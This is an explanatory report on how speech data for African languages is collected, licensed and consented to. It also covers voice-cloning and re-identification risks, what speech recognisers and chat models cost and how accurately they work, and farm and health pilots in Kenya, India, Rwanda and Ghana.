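|---|---|
| African Next Voices, all countries | "Fair compensation" |
| Swivuriso | Pay differed by language |
| WAXAL | Local language experts earned well above the local hourly average |
| NaijaVoices | It hired people to find and guide speakers, but gives no rates |
| Luganda on Common Voice | Internet data and monthly cash prizes |

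WAXAL's statement covers the experts who transcribed the speech, but not the 5,021 people who described the pictures. NaijaVoices calls its speakers "voice donors", and Emezue and colleagues don't say whether the project paid them. They call their method "data farming", meaning that communities should benefit from the work, not just supply data.

Later payments probably wouldn't add much for each person. If a company paid $12,200 for recordings by 480 people, the number who recorded isiXhosa for Swivuriso, each would get about $25 if the money were split equally. NOODL's developers offer a form that contributors can use to agree on their shares in advance. Under Esethu's approach, the $12,200 would instead pay for about 50 more hours of speech. That may do more for the language, but the original speakers wouldn't get any more money.

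### What WAXAL's partners own

Diack and colleagues write that WAXAL's African partners "retained full ownership" of the data they collected. The data are also public under CC BY, a licence the owner can't revoke. Makerere University therefore can't block or charge anyone who uses the published Luganda recordings under that licence. It could sell the same recordings on different terms, but few companies would pay for something they can download free.

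As owners, the partners can still insist on credit when somebody shares the recordings, control anything they haven't published, and choose a stricter licence for future recordings. They haven't kept much back, because the release includes the roughly 11,760 hours without transcripts. The public copy is on Google's Hugging Face page.

Diack's team also calls the project "community-owned". The owners are organisations, including two universities and the start-up Digital Umuganda. The paper doesn't describe any ownership rights for the speakers.

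### What speakers agree to

WAXAL's speakers consented to "research release under a permissive license", according to Diack and colleagues. CC BY also lets companies sell products trained on the recordings. Diack and colleagues don't say whether anyone explained this to the speakers. A person who agreed to help researchers might object to a call-centre product, or might welcome one in Luganda.

In workshops, Okorie found that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them. The Dholuo workshops are a better model than signing a form because people involved in the collection could discuss the choice of licence before release, though this takes more time.

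NaijaVoices recruiters explained the project in person, but about 1,400 of the speakers were under 18, and the paper doesn't state who gave consent for them.

#### Withdrawing after release

The papers on Swivuriso and NaijaVoices explain how people agreed to take part but not how they could withdraw. A publisher can remove someone's clips from the next version, but it can't delete copies on other people's computers, and CC BY lets those people keep using them. Swivuriso also has a permanent archived copy, which helps researchers repeat experiments but makes withdrawal harder.

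It is also hard to withdraw a voice once a developer has used it to train a recogniser, because removing one person's influence usually means training the model again without their recordings. Kenya's data protection law lets people withdraw consent, but doing so doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Speakers should therefore know before they record that publication is, in practice, permanent.

### Recognising and copying a voice

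Removing names doesn't make a voice anonymous. Software can reduce each clip to a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, then compare two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 for two identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Diack's team used this method to check how varied the voices were in WAXAL's studio recordings. Clips from the same speaker had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with about 0.25 for different speakers. The gap would probably be smaller for recordings made outdoors.

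Someone with a voice message from a neighbour could use voice-matching software to search a corpus for that person. If the software wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different voices, a search through WAXAL's 5,021 speakers would give about five false matches. The corpus also lists each speaker's language, gender and age group, which could rule out most of the false matches. A correct match could embarrass or harm a person who had talked about illness or debt. Swivuriso asked its speakers to avoid personal subjects and stores their identity details separately in encrypted form.

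Voice cloning, or making a synthetic copy of a person's voice, is a greater risk for people who recorded a lot of speech. WAXAL's 103 studio speakers averaged 2.4 hours each, and the 105 main voices in NaijaVoices averaged 5.7 hours. Current software can copy a voice from less than a minute of audio, so contributors who recorded only a little are also at risk. A criminal could use a copied voice to ask the speaker's relatives for money.

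Studio speakers know that their recordings will help to build synthetic voices, but they may not expect to hear themselves in an advertisement. Diack and colleagues acknowledge this issue and say they believe the technology's benefits outweigh unforeseen risks, but they don't report whether the speakers agree. Other developers built a Luganda voice from six women's Common Voice clips, and CC0 didn't require them to ask the women first.

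Swivuriso comes with a statement that restricts voice cloning. But CC BY allows people to use the data for any purpose, so the statement may only be a request. Neither CC BY nor NOODL licenses the speaker's privacy and publicity rights, so the speaker may have grounds to sue over a cloned voice. The speaker would first have to discover the clone and identify its maker, who may be in another country.

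Publishers could require people to apply for access to studio recordings and leave ordinary clips open. Hugging Face lets publishers approve such requests one by one. This would come too late for WAXAL's studio speakers, because anyone can already download their recordings.

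## What besides data decides whether people get a working service?

Most African languages still have too little speech data for any voice service to work. Luganda has enough for a usable recogniser, at least for some kinds of speech, so a Luganda service now also depends on the quality of the translation, the facts available to the language model, the wait for an answer and the cost of running the software. In the best-documented pilots, farmers in Kenya and India liked the advice they got, but the published results don't show whether it improved their harvests.

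### From a question to an answer

Suppose a farmer near Masaka, in southern Uganda, phones an advice line and asks in Luganda when to plant her beans. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, follow the same question through an automated service in Swahili. A Luganda service built the same way would work like this:

1. The phone line carries her voice to a computer, where a recogniser writes out the question in Luganda.
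2. Translation software turns the text into English.
3. Another program identifies the crop and fetches a weather forecast.
4. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, finds planting advice in a collection of documents and writes an answer.
5. Translation software turns the answer into Luganda, and a synthetic voice reads it to her.

Errors build up at each step. If the recogniser, the two translations, the language model and the voice each worked 95% of the time, independently of each other, about 77% of calls (0.95<sup>5</sup>) would get a good answer. A perfect recogniser would raise that only to about 81% (0.95<sup>4</sup>). More Luganda data could improve the translations and the voice too, but it wouldn't correct wrong planting dates in the documents.

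Translation can fail even when the transcript is right. Collis and colleagues found that two of the best systems for Hindi confused some spellings of the word for paddy rice with a word for money. A Luganda system would have to determine whether *omusujja* means malaria or some other fever.

The documents take a lot of work as well. Most of the services used dozens of farming guides, in some cases more than 100, which staff had to find, check and keep up to date. Most of the good material is in English, and translating a guide doesn't help if it leaves out a local crop.

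All five services in the project struggled to answer spoken questions consistently within five seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from what must have been about four minutes to just under ten seconds. It sent smaller audio files and used computers in the same country, an option that exists mainly in India.

### What a cheap phone or a small server can run

The most accurate recogniser for Luganda is too slow for a phone call unless it runs on expensive hardware. Olufemi and colleagues timed their fine-tuned models on real Luganda speech, using a single thread of a server processor (roughly, one worker among the many that such a chip can run at once):

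| Fine-tuned model | WER in Luganda | Time for a 10-second question | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 39.8% | 1 second | 1.0 GB |
| Whisper-Small | 24.9% | 6 seconds | 1.9 GB |
| MMS-300M | 16.7% | 2.4 seconds | 2.8 GB |
| Omnilingual, CTC form | 14.8% | 2.4 seconds | 3.2 GB |
| Omnilingual, LLM form | 11.2% | 40 seconds | 10.5 GB |

The LLM form runs four to five times slower than real time, while the CTC form runs about four times faster than real time. On a phone line, a 3.6-point gain in accuracy is hardly worth making the caller wait another 37 seconds. Whisper-Tiny is the fastest, but it gets two words in five wrong, and across the study's 19 languages it got stuck repeating itself in 1.2% of clips.

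A cheap phone would be slower than the server processor, and memory is an even harder limit. A program can't use 3.2 GB on a phone that has only 3 or 4 GB in total. Compression might solve this. The CTC model's 325 million parameters took up 1.3 GB in the test, at four bytes each, and would take up about 0.33 GB at one byte each. Olufemi's team gives no error rates for compressed models, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

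Most phones in Uganda aren't smartphones and can't run any of these models, so a server has to run them. If questions arrived one after another, a single processor thread could transcribe about 1,500 ten-second questions an hour with the CTC form and 90 with the LLM form. Real calls bunch together, so a service would need spare capacity to avoid queues.

A graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, removes much of the delay. Muchai and colleagues timed their 52 models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. These are the results for four versions of Omnilingual as released, with median error rates across 39 languages:

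| Omnilingual model | Median WER | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|
| LLM form, largest | 34% | 7.5 times faster |
| LLM form, smallest | 40% | 16 times faster |
| CTC form, largest | 39% | 128 times faster |
| CTC form, smallest | 54% | 639 times faster |

The largest CTC model is 17 times as fast as the largest LLM model, and its median error rate is only five percentage points higher. But speed is of little use without accuracy. Nvidia's Parakeet, the fastest of all 52 models, gets 97% of the words wrong, though it runs over 2,000 times faster than real time.

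For a small organisation, the main expense may be renting a chip while it sits idle. Suppose an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent. The largest LLM model, working constantly, would transcribe 7.5 hours of speech in that hour, at about 27 cents per hour of speech. An advice line that received one hour of calls a day but kept the chip running around the clock would pay $48 to transcribe that hour. It would do better to use the small CTC model on an ordinary processor, or a company that charges by use.

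### Chat models and African languages

The best chat models now cope with several major African languages, but they often lack facts about Africa. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in four Nigerian languages and translated them into English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about Nigeria for four of the models:

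| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 did as well in Hausa as in English, so the old report that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of Hausa sentences no longer applies to the best models. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on matching questions about Britain and the United States. In English, all eight models averaged about 50% accuracy on questions about those two countries and 20% on questions about Nigeria.

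In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, switching from English to Yoruba cut models' average accuracy on British and American questions from about 50% to 27%, so language makes a big difference when models can answer the questions in English. The researchers conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, which is true of their Nigerian questions, where the models gave few correct answers even in English.

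The team also let the models answer in English, which barely helped. They infer that when a model gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yoruba, it hasn't learned the fact. But the question was still in Yoruba, so the model may have misinterpreted it.

Questions about exact survey statistics are also unusually hard. In an English version of the test covering all 54 African countries, the best model correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. Its accuracy on questions about planting beans could fall anywhere in that range, so it makes sense to give the model documents to work from.

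The evidence for Ugandan languages is older. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about pictures in 15 African languages, including Luganda. On written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in the African languages as in English, while some freely downloadable models got almost nothing right when they had no list of answers to choose from. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 67 across 14 African languages, including Luganda, and scored 81 in English. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

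In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe a model failing on a perfectly typed sentence. They asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a Ugandan passport, and it took this as a question about the distance in kilometres from a place called Lobo, though *lobo* here means "country". The team works for Sunbird AI and chose the example to show the strengths of its own open models, which answered sensibly. In the team's tests, the larger model translated better than its rivals in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages.

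Some newer models process speech directly, avoiding separate recognition and translation steps. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) suggests this is risky with open models. On multiple-choice questions in spoken Yoruba and Zulu, several open models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and only Gemini remained usable.

Many languages have no test of how well models handle them. For example, about half of Namibian households mainly speak an Oshiwambo dialect at home. According to *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), the leading chat models produce text that looks like Oshiwambo, but no benchmark has measured how good it is.

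### Trials with farmers and health workers

The five farm advice services that Collis and colleagues describe ran in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation paid for them and the German development agency GIZ managed the project. Most of the paper's named authors work for one of the two. The research company 60 Decibels asked over 800 farmers, 38% of them women, how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less.

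The services scored about 60 on average, compared with 26 for other digital farming services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men. But 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or other higher qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers in general. A third of the farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

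Some farmers got good advice but couldn't afford to follow it. Half of those who hadn't applied what they learned said they lacked money or supplies such as seed. In January 2026 the partners were still preparing studies of harvests and incomes.

Language data did hold the project back in some places. The services worked in English, Swahili and Hindi, but the recognition and translation software for Kikuyu wasn't good enough for a service. The teams also found that speech doesn't suit everyone. Phone lines were essential for reaching many women and older people, but one team moved to a smartphone app with pictures because recording a question put off many first-time users.

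The best evidence in health comes from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Experts compared answers from five language models with those of local doctors and nurses. They did not know how any of the answers would affect a patient. On 105 questions asked and answered in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored higher than the clinicians, and the fifth produced no usable answers. The four models scored only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on a five-point scale.

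The models had an easier job than they would on a phone line. Nurses had thrown out 21% of the recordings, for reasons such as missing details or poor sound, and linguists had corrected every remaining transcript. The study therefore shows what a language model can do when speech recognition works perfectly. The experts also seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, which may be harder to follow over the phone.

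Field studies are needed to show whether such answers help patients. The health nonprofit PATH began enrolling Rwandan health workers in such a study in July 2025 (PATH, *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, 2025). PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes another study, of a voice assistant for health workers in Nigeria.

Some professionals want to keep a person in charge. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) tested a system in Ghana that drafts farming advice for government advisers to edit. The advisers in the pilot each served about 1,480 farmers on average, but they rejected fully automatic advice as unsafe. In the drafts, they changed details such as local pesticide brands and safety instructions. They also asked for voice messages in Twi and a way to save reports offline.

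### Buying a service or running an open model

Several African companies now sell speech technology to other businesses. The start-up Spitch offers speech recognition and synthetic voices in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Amharic through Cencori, a Nigerian cloud company (Whitehead, *Cencori and Spitch Partner*, 2026). South Africa's Lelapa AI is adding synthetic voices and plans to sell outside Africa (Whitehead, *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa*, 2026). AethexAI sells automated agents that hold conversations, and has added more than 25 African languages to them (Whitehead, *AethexAI Adds 25+ African Languages to Voice Agents With Kora 2.0*, 2026). NKENNEAi announced in a sponsored article that it had launched its first recogniser and synthetic voice, both in Swahili, in September (TechCabal, *NKENNEAi launches its first African language speech models, starting with Swahili*,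 2026).

Intron, which makes Sahara, is the only African company with Luganda results in the comparisons described earlier, and it ran those tests itself. Sahara's lead on speech that mixes Luganda and English is large enough to give a call centre in Kampala good reason to try it. Buying a service also saves a small organisation from hiring engineers and running a server.

An organisation that uses an open model can fine-tune it on recordings of its own callers, keep those recordings private and carry on if a supplier withdraws its service, as OpenAI is doing with hosted Whisper. But open models can have restrictive licences. Olufemi's team released its fine-tuned MMS models under terms that forbid commercial use, because Meta's original has the same terms. A start-up could instead use the team's CTC version of Omnilingual, which is also slightly more accurate in Luganda. The team warns that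 error rates are still too high to use the models in areas such as healthcare without further testing.

Some companies promise speech technology that works without servers. VoxNexus' *Speaks Your Language, No Internet Needed* (2026) advertises software for affordable Android phones that recognises 36 languages offline, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Its public demonstration was in Spanish and English, at the launch of one of MediaTek's most powerful phone chips, so it is little evidence of how well the software recognises Hausa on a cheap phone.

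### What governments pay for

Grants, rather than government contracts, fund many of these services. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes examples in health, farming and justice.

Rwanda has taken a simpler tool beyond the pilot stage. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a smartphone app that takes community health workers through a fixed series of questions. By December 2024, the app had reached 1,500 of about 60,000 workers. The app doesn't use a language model, so it may handle unusual cases badly, but officials can check every possible path through it in advance.

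Checking a language model's answers could cost a government far more than producing them. Rutunda and colleagues put the price of an answer in Kinyarwanda at $0.0044, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's. If all 60,000 health workers asked one question every working day, the answers would cost about $66,000 a year. Having experts assess each one would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of what the study paid them. Checking a random 1% would cost about $140,000, still about twice as much as the answers.
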